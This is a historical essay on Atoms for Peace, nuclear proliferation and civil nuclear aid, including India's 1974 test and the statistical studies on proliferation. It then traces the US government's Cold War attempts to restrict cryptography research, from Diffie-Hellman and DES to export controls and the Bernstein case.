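President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. He predicted that knowledge of the bomb would spread to other countries, "possibly all others" (Eisenhower Library, *"Atoms for Peace" Address Before the General Assembly of the United Nations*, 1953). He asked the governments with nuclear material, including the Soviet Union, to contribute some of it to a new international agency, which would guard it and distribute it for medicine, agriculture and electricity. He hoped this would begin to reduce the destructive power of the world's stockpiles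 and open a new channel for talks.

Eisenhower presented it as an advantage that the pool could start before anyone had agreed on worldwide inspection. This made his offer easier to accept than Baruch's, but it also meant that nuclear material could begin to move before governments had settled how to police it.

A shared pool of uranium could slow an arms race, because uranium given to the agency cannot go into a bomb. But Eisenhower's aides wanted contributing to be harder for the Soviets than for the United States. Krige quotes their suggestion that the United States give an amount it could spare "but which it would be difficult for the Soviets to match". The Soviets would have to either weaken their much smaller arsenal or look ungenerous.

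Three weeks before the speech, the AEC had sent the budget office two draft bills, one to let private companies develop nuclear technology and the other to loosen secrecy. The bills led to the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which Eisenhower signed on 30 August. The government could now export nuclear materials and technology under formal agreements if the recipient promised not to use them for weapons. By February 1956 officials had reviewed 25,000 technical reports. They released about a third completely and opened another quarter to industrial engineers with a limited security clearance, but kept weapon designs secret.

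### The Geneva conference

The most dramatic release came in August 1955, at a twelve-day United Nations conference in Geneva attended by more than 1,400 delegates from 73 countries. The published proceedings included over 550 American papers, and the American delegation gave full engineering details of civil plants that were running or under construction. The United States also flew in a working 10-kilowatt reactor from Oak Ridge, its nuclear centre in Tennessee, and set it up outside the conference hall, where technically qualified visitors could operate it. Switzerland bought the reactor afterwards for $180,000.

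The most sensitive papers dealt with reprocessing. American chemists explained how to separate plutonium from used fuel with the solvent tributyl phosphate, the basis of the PUREX process that reprocessing plants still use.

Officials understood the implications within two months. Harold Knapp, an AEC analyst, drafted a paper on the programme's risks, which the State Department's Philip Farley summarised in a secret memo, the National Security Archive's *Control of Peacetime Uses of Atomic Energy* (1955). Knapp wrote that any reasonably advanced industrial country could now learn from published sources how to build a plant that would separate about 20 kilograms of plutonium a year. The plant would cost about $500,000, and a reactor to supply it another $10 million to $15 million. He named the Netherlands, Israel and Argentina among the countries for which a weapons capability was "not remote".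 He thought the spread of reactors and separation plants was more dangerous than the fuel Washington might send abroad.

### Agreements, fuel and training

Turkey signed the first research agreement in June 1955. In a secret progress report covering the period to February 1957, the State Department and AEC (1957) counted 43 agreements. They listed 33 countries with research agreements and eight with power reactor agreements. The United States offered to pay half the cost of a research reactor, up to $350,000. Twelve countries had ordered 16 research reactors from American manufacturers.

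The president had set aside 20,000 kilograms of uranium-235 for use abroad, about 11,200 of which were already committed or pledged. Countries could lease fuel for research reactors. For other uses they paid the same price as American customers, about $16 a gram for uranium enriched to 20 per cent, and the United States offered to buy back the plutonium their reactors produced. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Research Reactors for Foreign Application* records that the National Security Council had ruled that the fuel should not be of weapons quality. Enrichment was therefore limited to 20 per cent, except for small quantities used for research and for testing materials.

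The United States offered training as well as hardware. The *Special Report on the U.S. Program to Develop Peaceful Uses* (1954) included plans for a reactor school at Argonne National Laboratory. By February 1957 the school had 116 foreign graduates from 34 countries, and foreign representatives had made 1,224 unclassified visits to AEC sites.

Documents and people travelled much faster than uranium. The State Department and AEC acknowledged in 1957 that the United States had not yet shipped a sizeable quantity of enriched uranium to any one country. Washington could not recall the Geneva papers, though it could still have withheld fuel from a recipient that broke its promises.

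### The agency and its safeguards

Governments unanimously approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in October 1956, and the agency began work in 1957. Eisenhower pledged it 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and promised to match whatever other members contributed before July 1960. The Soviet Union offered 50 kilograms and Britain 20. The planned bank of nuclear material was never created, because supplier governments preferred to deal with their customers directly. Almost five years after the agency's founding, a committee of the U.S. Congress was still considering whether to give the IAEA a major role in American nuclear aid.

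The agency mattered more for its *safeguards*, the inspections and accounting meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. American agreements contained similar rules, and the policy called for recipients' used fuel to be reprocessed in the United States or under acceptable international arrangements. The new system relied on inspecting plants owned by individual governments, an approach that Acheson and Lilienthal's group had concluded in 1946 could not work.

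Inspection was also slow to start, and by early 1957 American inspectors had carried out none under the agreements. India seemed determined to avoid safeguards, and the Soviet Union had given an evasive reply about common rules for suppliers. The State Department and AEC also noticed that their own instructions mentioned the diversion of material the United States supplied but not of plutonium made in the recipient's reactor, which was at least as important. The Arms Control Association concludes that Washington did not enforce its rules strictly enough and that other suppliers were even laxer.

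US officials knew that sharing nuclear technology could spread weapons. In September 1955 Isidor Rabi, who chaired the AEC's main scientific advisory committee, warned the State Department that without effective international controls even India would start making nuclear weapons once it was producing plutonium.

### Why Washington did it

Propaganda was a motive from the start. C. D. Jackson, whom Eisenhower had recruited from the publisher Time Inc., wanted to challenge what he saw as the Soviet Union's near-monopoly on talk about peace. Krige also connects the programme with the outcry over Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test whose fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bravo took place in March 1954, three months after the speech, so it cannot explain why Eisenhower proposed the programme, though it may help explain why Washington pursued it so energetically.

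Commercial motives also favoured release. General Electric and Westinghouse did not want to develop power reactors without financial guarantees, and the AEC could point to export markets and a contest for prestige to persuade them. American companies also faced competition, with about 50 British companies exhibiting at the Geneva trade fair compared with 16 American ones. American reactors ran on enriched uranium, while Britain, France and Canada promoted designs that used natural uranium. Krige suggests that Washington may have favoured enriched fuel because customers would depend on American supplies and accept American supervision. But India and, to a lesser degree, Japan were reluctant to depend on the United States, and the State Department and AEC thought that both were planning their own sources of nuclear material, free of outside control.

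The agreements also served America's alliances and its need for uranium. Belgium, Brazil and South Africa, which all had uranium to sell, were among the early partners. NATO members gained experience with nuclear materials as the alliance was coming to rely on nuclear weapons.

The least obvious motive was intelligence. In 1950 a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner had recommended that American scientists use international meetings to find out what foreign researchers were doing. The recommendation was in a secret appendix to a report for the State Department. Krige sees Geneva as a chance to do this, and notes that Rabi, who helped to plan the conference, had sat on Berkner's panel. That does not show that anyone organised the conference mainly for spying, but it did provide useful information. American delegates had met few Soviet scientists for almost a decade and were surprised by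 how good they were.

### The Soviet reply

Moscow responded coolly to Eisenhower's speech, objecting that governments could hand over a little uranium and go on making bombs with the rest. It also repeated its request for a promise not to use nuclear weapons. In April 1954 it raised the more awkward objection that peaceful reactors would themselves produce material for weapons. Knapp reached much the same conclusion the following year.

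The Soviet government nevertheless agreed that September to continue the talks. It wanted influence over the new agency and contact with foreign scientists, and did not want the United States to dominate civil nuclear energy. It also had its own achievement to show, a 5,000-kilowatt reactor near Moscow that had started up in June 1954 and was the first in the world to supply a public electricity grid. In January 1955 it announced nuclear aid for China, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Romania and East Germany, including research reactors. Yugoslavia and Egypt received offers later. Elsewhere, according to the State Department and AEC, the Soviet Union offered at most isotopes and training.

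The contest for prestige probably spread reactors more widely, although American disclosure did not create Soviet interest in civil nuclear power. The contest also made Soviet policy inconsistent. Moscow had warned that peaceful technology could be used for bombs, but it supported India and other developing countries when they resisted strict safeguards.

### Effects on the arms race

The United States and the Soviet Union did cooperate by taking part in the Geneva conference, approving the IAEA's statute and holding technical talks on how to detect the diversion of nuclear fuel. Farley told Secretary of State John Foster Dulles in October 1955 that the two countries had a common interest in keeping the bomb from others, and that there were signs the Soviet side recognised it. This was a change from 1946, when they could not agree on the order in which to disclose and disarm.

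It is harder to show that the programme made them less afraid of each other. During the Geneva scientific conference, Moscow announced that it would cut its armed forces by 640,000. But the leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had held a summit in the same city weeks before, so little of the credit for the cut can go to the conference.

What they learned at Geneva also alarmed some Americans. The Soviet physicist Vladimir Veksler described a nearly complete particle accelerator that would reach 10 billion electron volts. The American physicist Frederick Seitz called for a Defense Department programme in high-energy physics to keep the United States' lead. Congressman Melvin Price, who had attended the conference, concluded that the country was training too few scientists and engineers. Sputnik had a similar effect two years later.

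Weapons building did not slow. During Eisenhower's eight years in office, the American stockpile grew from 1,005 weapons to more than 20,000. The Soviet stockpile rose from about 120 in 1953 to about 1,600 in 1960, by the usual estimates. In October 1953, before the speech, Eisenhower had approved a strategy that relied heavily on nuclear weapons, so Atoms for Peace did not cause the American build-up. But the uranium he offered was too little to restrain it. Knapp estimated that power reactors around the world would need about 1,000 kilograms of uranium-235 a year in the late 1950s, a small share of what he presumed American plants were producing.

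The programme may even have made the build-up easier to defend. The State Department and AEC wrote in 1957 that American policy on nuclear weapons, especially testing, had become more acceptable abroad because of the parallel work on peaceful uses. They called this a substantial achievement but admitted they could not measure it.

Disclosure also did not address the main source of fear. Delegates at Geneva exchanged reactor designs and research results, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union revealed how many bombs or missiles it had or planned to build. The conference therefore did nothing to prevent the missile-gap scare a few years later.

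## Whether civil nuclear help spread the bomb

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the desert at Pokhran. Canada had supplied the research reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied heavy water for the reactor. Both countries had given their help for peaceful purposes, and the Indian government insisted that the explosion was peaceful. The test is the clearest case of a country turning civil nuclear help into a bomb, but India also had other suppliers and capable scientists, so it is unclear how much the help mattered.

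### The reactor and the plant at Trombay

Indian nuclear research began before Atoms for Peace and independence. In 1944 the physicist Homi Bhabha asked his late uncle's charitable trust to pay for a school of fundamental physics. The trust agreed, and the Tata Institute opened the following year (Sarkar 2022, *Ploughshares and Swords*). Bhabha and his colleagues later worked with many foreign agencies and companies at once, a strategy Sarkar calls "hyperdiversification". They obtained equipment with civil and military uses and avoided relying on any one supplier.

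According to Sarkar's *From the Peaceful Atom to the Peaceful Explosion*, France and India negotiated an agreement in 1951, two years before Eisenhower's speech. France provided technology, India provided beryllium, and their scientists studied a reactor that would use the metal to slow neutrons. Both countries' atomic energy commissions had found American secrecy an obstacle.

Under a 1956 agreement, Canada supplied the reactor that made the plutonium for India's 1974 test. It started up in 1960 at Trombay, near Bombay, and became known as CIRUS, for Canada-India Reactor with US heavy water. Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. It slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, so a reactor that uses it can run on natural uranium. CIRUS could produce 40 megawatts of heat. If it ran two-thirds of the time, it would make about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough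 for at least one bomb.

The United States sold India the first 10 tons of heavy water in February 1955, years before the CIRUS reactor was ready. The Arms Control Association links this eagerness to fears that the Soviet Union and China would try to draw India towards the communist bloc. Neither Canada nor the United States obtained a right to inspect the reactor, and both relied on India's promise of peaceful use.

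American officials were stricter about other deals. In May 1955 they offered India a standard agreement for a research reactor, but Bhabha declined and asked for a power reactor without the main safeguards, which he called "more or less of an insult to India's peaceful intentions". The Americans replied that they would consider selling a reactor only if India accepted international safeguards.

India extracted the plutonium at a reprocessing plant in Trombay, which began operating in 1964. The plant used the PUREX process, whose chemistry the Americans had published at the Geneva conference, where Bhabha presided. An American company, Vitro International, prepared design drawings for the plant. Indian engineers built and ran it, and no foreign inspectors had access.

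Indian scientists designed the explosive device themselves. In January 1955 Bhabha had asked an American embassy official for technical information on the effects of nuclear explosions, but Washington had refused. In 1972 the scientists started PURNIMA, a small plutonium-fuelled reactor, and measurements from it helped them understand how a chain reaction grows in plutonium.

India defended the test by arguing that its promises of peaceful use did not rule out peaceful nuclear explosions. The United States was itself studying whether nuclear explosions could dig canals and harbours, in a programme called Plowshare. American officials had told India in 1970 that they would regard any nuclear explosion as a breach of the heavy-water contract. India did not accept this, and the warning had little force without inspections or an agreed penalty.

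### How much the outside help mattered

American contributions included heavy water, published chemistry, training and help with designing the reprocessing plant. Canada supplied the reactor. France gave India early experience of reactor research and was a possible alternative supplier. Indian engineers built the reprocessing plant, and India designed the explosive and decided to use it.

The amount of American funding is a poor guide to how much each project helped India build the bomb. The Arms Control Association puts American loans and grants for India's nuclear programme at more than $93 million between 1954 and 1974, three-quarters of which went to the country's first nuclear power station, at Tarapur. Sarkar reports that India chose partly safeguarded American reactors in 1963 over a French offer of reactors without safeguards because an American bank offered a favourable loan. Tarapur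 was under inspection and did not supply the plutonium for the test. A few tons of heavy water used in an uninspected reactor contributed more to the bomb.

The heavy water probably saved India some time. India opened its own heavy-water plant at Nangal in 1962. At its planned output of about 14 tonnes a year, the plant could have filled CIRUS by about 1964, four years after the reactor started. The time saved was probably four years at most, because India might have bought heavy water elsewhere, as Israel did from Norway in 1959.

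The time saved by the Geneva papers is harder to estimate. They spared Indian chemists the work of discovering a workable process, but France was already building its own reprocessing plant and might have helped India. A delay in producing plutonium also might not have delayed the test. India could separate plutonium from 1964 but did not explode a device for another ten years, while its scientists worked on the design and its leaders argued over whether to go ahead. Atoms for Peace made a bomb cheaper and probably available sooner, but India may well have built one without it.

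### Iran and Sweden

The 5-megawatt research reactor that the United States supplied to Iran mattered mainly as a justification for enrichment. The reactor, which started up in Tehran in 1967, could not make much plutonium because it was small and its enriched fuel contained little uranium-238, from which plutonium is made. The fuel was more dangerous, because it was weapons-grade uranium. American officials had limited exported fuel to 20 per cent enrichment in the 1950s, but the limit did not last. Nuclear Engineering International puts American exports of highly enriched uranium at more than 25 tons, to 30 countries, and Soviet exports at more than 11 tons.

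After the 1979 revolution, Argentina helped Iran convert the Tehran reactor to fuel enriched to just under 20 per cent. In 2010 Iran began enriching its own uranium to that level, which is most of the way to weapons grade, saying that the reactor needed fuel. The enrichment technology came from elsewhere. In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) names China and Pakistan as the suppliers of Iran's most sensitive nuclear help. Iran was still running the reactor in early 2025.

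Sweden received American heavy water, as India did, but never built a bomb. Miller describes how Swedish officials planned their nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s so that it could also produce plutonium for weapons. By the early 1960s this plan was in trouble. Using the American heavy water for weapons would have violated the spirit of Sweden's agreement with Washington, and the reprocessing plant Sweden also needed would not make commercial sense until 1975.

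Swedish officials then concluded that reactors using ordinary water and enriched uranium would be cheaper. The United States kept the price of enriched uranium low, partly to encourage such choices. But buying American fuel meant accepting American inspections, and a weapons programme would have put Sweden's electricity plans at risk. Miller acknowledges that Sweden had other reasons to give up on nuclear weapons and that it was more likely to respond to American pressure because it was a friendly country.

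The comparison suggests that help restrains a country when it creates a need for more help. Sweden came to depend on imported fuel. India could fuel CIRUS with its own uranium and separate the plutonium in its own plant, so its suppliers had little left to withhold.

### Why the statistical studies disagree

The results of statistical studies are hard to compare because researchers define nuclear help so differently. Fuhrmann uses the broadest definition, with data covering more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements between pairs of countries. Even training and research reactors seem to raise the risk of proliferation, and he argues that this is because they make a weapons programme cheaper, and so more tempting to a government that later faces a threat. He developed the argument in his 2012 book, *Atomic Assistance*.

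In *Correspondence* (*International Security*, 2010), Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues responded to the 2009 article, and Fuhrmann replied. Kroenig's own research points to a narrower cause, *sensitive assistance*, which he defines as help with designing or building a weapon, a significant supply of weapons-grade material, or help with building an enrichment or reprocessing plant that could produce such material. Training, research reactors and power stations do not qualify.

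Kroenig estimates the yearly risk that a country will acquire nuclear weapons, using data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. After allowing for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and other factors, he finds that sensitive assistance raises this risk by 711 per cent. Among countries that already had weapons programmes, the increase is 338 per cent. The second estimate is a better guide to the effect of help because it compares countries that were all trying to build a bomb.

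When Kroenig matches recipients with similar countries that received no such help, the estimated increase rises to more than 1,200 per cent, though he could not match them on whether they secretly wanted a bomb. The estimate also depends on very few cases, since only three of the nine countries that acquired nuclear weapons in the period (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. Kroenig gets similar results when he drops any one of the three, but each test then depends on the other two.

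*Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, a 2014 article by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, associates technical aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency with a greater likelihood of proliferation when the aid relates to the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from uranium mining to the handling of used fuel. This finding is awkward for the agency because it also runs the safeguards against proliferation.

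Miller asks whether countries with nuclear power stations are more likely to start weapons programmes. From 1954 to 2000, the yearly chance of starting one was 0.17 per cent for countries with a working power reactor and 0.25 per cent for countries without one. Counting reactors under construction reverses the result, to 0.51 per cent for countries with a reactor and 0.20 per cent for those without. These percentages come from very few events, since countries with reactors started one weapons programme in the first comparison and four in the second.

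Rich industrial countries are more likely to have both nuclear power stations and the means to build weapons, so Miller allows for such differences in further tests. Nuclear energy is negatively associated with starting a weapons programme in seven of nine models, but the association is not statistically significant at the usual 95 per cent level in any of the nine. In a model that includes reactors under construction and allows for wealth and industry, a nuclear energy programme raises the odds of starting a weapons programme by about 40 per cent, while industrial capacity multiplies them by more than seven. There are too few cases to rule out a modest increase in risk, but the results give little support for a large one.

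India shows how much the definitions matter. Fuhrmann's approach counts India's civil agreements. Kroenig's list of twelve recipients of sensitive assistance omits India, although an American company had helped design its reprocessing plant and American scientists had published the process. Miller counts India as having an energy programme because it was building a power station, but his measure excludes CIRUS because it was a research reactor.

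Other classifications are just as debatable. Kroenig's list includes Egypt, for French help with reprocessing, yet his case discussions describe Egypt as repeatedly failing to find a supplier. Miller objects that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a power reactor. Those agreements are a poor measure for a study of power stations but more relevant to a study of Atoms for Peace, because the programme offered training and research reactors long before most recipients could build a power station.

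How suppliers chose which countries to help could bias the results in either direction. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) finds that suppliers favour their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democracies favour other democracies. A country with a dangerous enemy has more reason to want a bomb, which could make civil help look more harmful than it is, but an ally under American nuclear protection has less reason to want one, which could make the help look safer than it is.

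The studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Help with enrichment or reprocessing gives a country the means to produce bomb material, and the evidence that it aids proliferation is fairly strong. Power stations seem to add little risk on their own. The evidence is weakest for training and research reactors, which made up most of Atoms for Peace. Fuhrmann's study covers them directly but cannot fully separate the effect of the help from the motives of the governments that sought it.

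### Safeguards, leverage and the treaty

Leonard Weiss concluded in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2003 that Atoms for Peace had accelerated proliferation by helping some countries build more advanced arsenals than they otherwise would have. Peter Lavoy, writing for the Arms Control Association, accepts this but considers it incomplete. He agrees that India, Israel and Pakistan diverted American help to military use, and that India and Pakistan would have found it much harder to build a bomb without it. But he also credits the programme with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the safeguards and the norm against proliferation that later held other countries back.

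Lavoy writes that these controls detected and stopped attempts to misuse civil technology in Argentina, Brazil, Taiwan and South Korea. But he also writes that American promotion created an appetite for nuclear research in Argentina and Brazil, which had no earlier programmes. If so, the controls in those two countries were partly containing a problem that Atoms for Peace had helped to create.

Taiwan is a better example of leverage. It started a nuclear energy programme in the 1970s, soon after it had begun working on weapons. According to Miller, its officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands over the weapons work, and most favoured accepting them because they expected nuclear power to supply half of the island's electricity and Washington controlled the fuel. South Korea also gave up its programme in the late 1970s, after the United States threatened to cut off nuclear supplies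 and Canada threatened to withhold power reactors. These supplies were only part of the pressure, because both governments also feared losing American military protection.

Civil programmes also made secret weapons work easier to notice. Miller compares 60 American intelligence assessments of countries that were pursuing nuclear weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 15 per cent of cases where the country had a power reactor operating or under construction, and in 52 per cent of cases where it did not. Countries with these reactors faced American sanctions in 29 per cent of the years in which they pursued weapons, compared with 9 per cent for the others. But assessments of countries with reactors were not much more accurate overall, because analysts overestimated their weapons programmes more often.

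Leverage failed when a country did not need the supplier enough or the supplier wanted something else more. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s but later waived them for geopolitical reasons. South Africa's leaders expected sanctions to continue because of apartheid even if they stopped their weapons programme.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, turned the promises in separate supply agreements into a general bargain. Members without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and accepted international safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology. The IAEA had adopted its first safeguards rules in 1961, and the United States had begun asking it to take over the inspections in American agreements. Officials at the time saw these inspections as a stopgap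 until governments agreed on disarmament, but by 1968 the inspections had become a working system that the treaty could build on.

Atoms for Peace deserves some, but not all, of the credit for the treaty's effect. The United States and the Soviet Union had their own reasons to oppose new nuclear powers, and might have sought a ban even if they had shared less nuclear technology. The treaty also kept a weakness of the earlier programme. It allows enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes, so a government can come close to building a bomb while claiming to obey the rules. India never joined, objecting that the treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep weapons it denied to everyone else.

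### Suppliers after the Indian test

The 1974 test made suppliers much less willing to share. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days and ended it in 1976. The main exporting countries began meeting in London in 1975 and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Their guidelines, published in 1978, called for safeguards on listed exports and restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. That year the United States made nuclear exports conditional on safeguards at all of the buyer's nuclear facilities, including those it had built itself. The group adopted a similar rule in 1992.

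A supplier's government could be divided, as France's was after the test. Its atomic energy commission congratulated its Indian counterpart, while its foreign ministry began renegotiating nuclear contracts to obtain stricter safeguards. According to Sarkar, the Indian ambassador in Paris advised his government to accept the stricter terms, reasoning that if France was lenient with India, it would also be lenient over the reprocessing plant it had agreed to supply to Pakistan. France abandoned the Pakistani contract in 1978 but would not announce the decision because it feared a backlash at home.

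The new controls worked best where buyers still needed equipment or fuel. Suppliers' leverage depends on who dominates the market. The Belfer Center (2017) warns that the decline of the American nuclear industry leaves Washington less able to use trade to enforce non-proliferation rules. Even in the 1980s, when the United States stopped supplying fuel for Tarapur, France supplied it instead.

Controls on know-how had a more basic limit. The American law of 1978 restricted exports of information important to building or running enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water plants, but only if it was not already public. The law could keep later improvements from spreading, but it did not cover what the Geneva papers had already published.

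## Cryptography: from state secret to published standard

American officials chose to publish the reactor papers at Geneva, but university researchers published modern cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, in the 1970s without any such official decision. The National Security Agency (NSA) spent more than twenty years trying to limit the damage it expected, and by 2000 it had lost most of the argument. A new dispute began in 2026, after AI companies found weaknesses in codes that people already rely on.

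### The value of reading a rival's messages

A government that can read a rival's messages learns what the rival plans and how strong it is. During the Second World War, British and American codebreakers read large amounts of German traffic enciphered on the Enigma machine, which helped the Allies steer convoys away from submarines. This advantage is easily lost, because a rival that suspects its messages are being read will change its codes. If it has also learned to design better ones, the codebreakers may never read its messages again.

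In 1976 the NSA had reason to think it was close to another success of this size. *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998), a formerly top-secret history written for the agency, quotes a panel under William Perry, later secretary of defense, that had reviewed the agency's codebreaking. The panel thought the new generation of cipher machines was, relatively speaking, no harder to break than Enigma had been. That November, two researchers at Stanford University published a paper that opened part of cryptography to everyone.

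### Agreeing on a secret in public

Encryption scrambles a message with a *key*, a secret number that the receiver needs to unscramble it. Until the 1970s the two sides had to share the key beforehand, often by courier. Armies and embassies could do this, but it was impractical for a bank with thousands of customers. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman's "New Directions in Cryptography" showed how two strangers could agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper heard everything they sent.

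Here is the method with small numbers. Alice and Bob openly agree to use 5 and 23. Alice secretly picks 3, works out 5³ = 125, divides by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 10. Bob secretly picks 7, works out 5⁷ = 78,125, divides by 23 and sends Alice the remainder, 17. Alice then raises Bob's 17 to her secret power, 17³ = 4,913, and divides by 23, which leaves 14. Bob does the same with Alice's 10 and his own secret power, 10⁷ = 10,000,000, and also gets 14. Both have in effect raised 5 to the power 3 × 7, so they now share the key 14 without either having sent it.

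The eavesdropper knows 5, 23, 10 and 17. To find the key, she has to work out which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 23, and with a number that small she can try every power. Real systems use numbers more than 600 digits long. Nobody has published a way to solve the problem at that size in a practical time on an ordinary computer, though a large enough quantum computer could do it.

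The paper also proposed digital signatures, in which the signer uses a private key and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT turned the idea into a working system, RSA, whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. They offered to mail their report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), who interviewed several people involved in the dispute, reports that they received 7,000 requests.

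Silencing Diffie and Hellman would probably have gained the NSA only a few years. Ralph Merkle had reached a similar idea on his own as a student at Berkeley. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had discovered the essentials of both systems between 1970 and 1974, though Britain kept this secret until 1997. The NSA accepted that the Stanford work had not drawn on classified material but, according to its own history, still "regarded the technique as classified."

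### The Data Encryption Standard

Meanwhile, the US government was preparing to publish its own cipher. In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards asked industry for a way to protect sensitive but unclassified computer data. IBM had a candidate, Lucifer, which it had begun adapting for banks after Lloyds asked how to secure its cash machines. The NSA gave an IBM researcher, Walter Tuchman, a security clearance and worked on the design with him.

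Johnson describes an agency in which some officials opposed helping at all, while others argued that protecting American communications mattered more in the long run than reading foreign ones. The NSA also had a self-interested reason to take part, since one widely used cipher might drive out its competitors and leave the agency with fewer kinds to worry about.

Much of the public argument concerned the length of the key. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. Corrigan-Gibbs reports that the NSA wanted to cut IBM's key from 64 bits to 48, and that they compromised on 56. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, 1/256 as many as a 64-bit key. Academic critics thought a machine costing around $9 million could break the cipher, a price that an intelligence agency could afford but most criminals could not.

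This was roughly what the agency had intended. Admiral Bobby Inman, who became its director in July 1977, said decades later that the agency had wanted a cipher good enough to keep out everyone except a country making a dedicated effort. In 1979 he had publicly called the charge of tampering "totally false".

But the NSA had also made the cipher stronger in one respect. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) notes that some of the agency's changes protected against differential cryptanalysis, an attack that compares how small differences between messages affect the scrambled output. Few people outside the NSA and IBM knew of the attack, and academics did not publish it until around 1990. The designers could not explain their changes without revealing the attack, so outsiders suspected a hidden trap door. A Senate committee cleared the NSA, but many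 academics remained suspicious.

The Data Encryption Standard became official in 1977, and by 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used it. Critics had warned that its key was too short, and they were eventually proved right. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days.

### Attempts to stop publication

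In July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that its journals and a coming conference might break the law on arms exports by spreading work on encryption. Meyer gave only a home address, but reporters at *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. A Senate committee later concluded that he had acted on his own initiative, but he had been promoting the same idea inside the agency.

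Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that he could probably publish legally. As Hellman remembered it, the lawyer added that the university would defend him in court but could not go to jail for him. Stanford would have found it harder to justify paying students' legal bills, so at the conference that October Hellman presented the work of two students, Merkle and Steve Pohlig, while they stood beside him on the stage. Nobody was prosecuted, and the letter gave the research national publicity.

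The government also restricted cryptography more directly, by imposing secrecy orders on patent applications. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied to patent an encryption device. In 1978 the Patent Office told him that he faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed how it worked to anyone but federal agents. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. The NSA's own research staff thought the scrambler relied on techniques that were already public, but Inman chose to be cautious. Both cases caused an outcry, and the government lifted the orders within months.

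Inman also sought a law like the Atomic Energy Act. His lawyers drafted a bill for a US Cryptologic Board that could restrict sensitive information for up to five years, with offenders facing up to five years in prison. Johnson calls it "basically dead on arrival". Congress wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade, and the Carter administration wanted to protect academic freedom. Nuclear secrecy had begun with knowledge that the government owned, produced in factories that only it could build, whereas a cryptographer needed little more than paper and a computer. Hellman also pointed out that researchers would give a hundred talks before they submitted anything for publication.

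Some NSA officials preferred to do nothing. They argued that any public debate would alert other governments, especially in the Third World, to the weakness of their own codes and send them looking for better machines. The worry was sensible, but the Meyer affair had already made it harder to keep the subject quiet.

Persuasion worked better than threats. Inman went to Berkeley, where he and the faculty talked past each other for an hour until the vice chancellor asked the faculty to suppose that Inman was telling the truth about the danger. They then began to discuss compromises. In 1981 a study group under the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA when they submitted them to journals. The agency could request changes but not impose them, and an author who objected could appeal to a five-member committee. Davida, a member of the group,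 dissented because he feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, counted about 46 papers reviewed under the scheme by then. The NSA had objected to two, and it settled both cases with the authors. Two objections are too few to show that the scheme protected much. Diffie–Hellman and RSA were already public, and an author determined to publish sensitive work did not have to take part. The NSA itself worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. In 1996 the National Research Council found the scheme still in operation and saw no lasting harm to research, but Inman remembered it falling apart after a decade as uses for cryptography multiplied.

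The agency could also influence research through funding, but this did not always work either. It had reviewed and approved the National Science Foundation grant that Rivest used to develop RSA. According to the agency's internal history, his proposal was so general that reviewers "did not spot the threat". In 1980 the agency offered to fund work by Adleman in the foundation's place, but he feared that it would classify his results, and the foundation paid for the research.

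### Export controls and the Bernstein case

Controls on products lasted much longer than attempts to control papers. American law listed encryption with weapons, and in the mid-1990s a company usually needed a State Department licence to export anything with a key longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, about 65,000 times fewer than a Data Encryption Standard key. Companies had to maintain a weaker version for foreign customers or sell it to everyone.

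In 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but let officials with legal authority recover the key. Almost every written comment on the plan opposed it. The government still adopted the plan as a voluntary standard in 1994, but few people bought the equipment.

The distinction between a product and a publication was also becoming hard to defend. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years without bringing charges. In 1995 MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book. The book needed no export licence, unlike the same code on a disk, even though a reader overseas could scan the pages and run the program.

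Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, took this problem to court in 1995. He wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department had told him he would need an arms licence. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and an appeals panel agreed in May 1999 that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. But the court then withdrew that opinion so that more judges could rehear the case.

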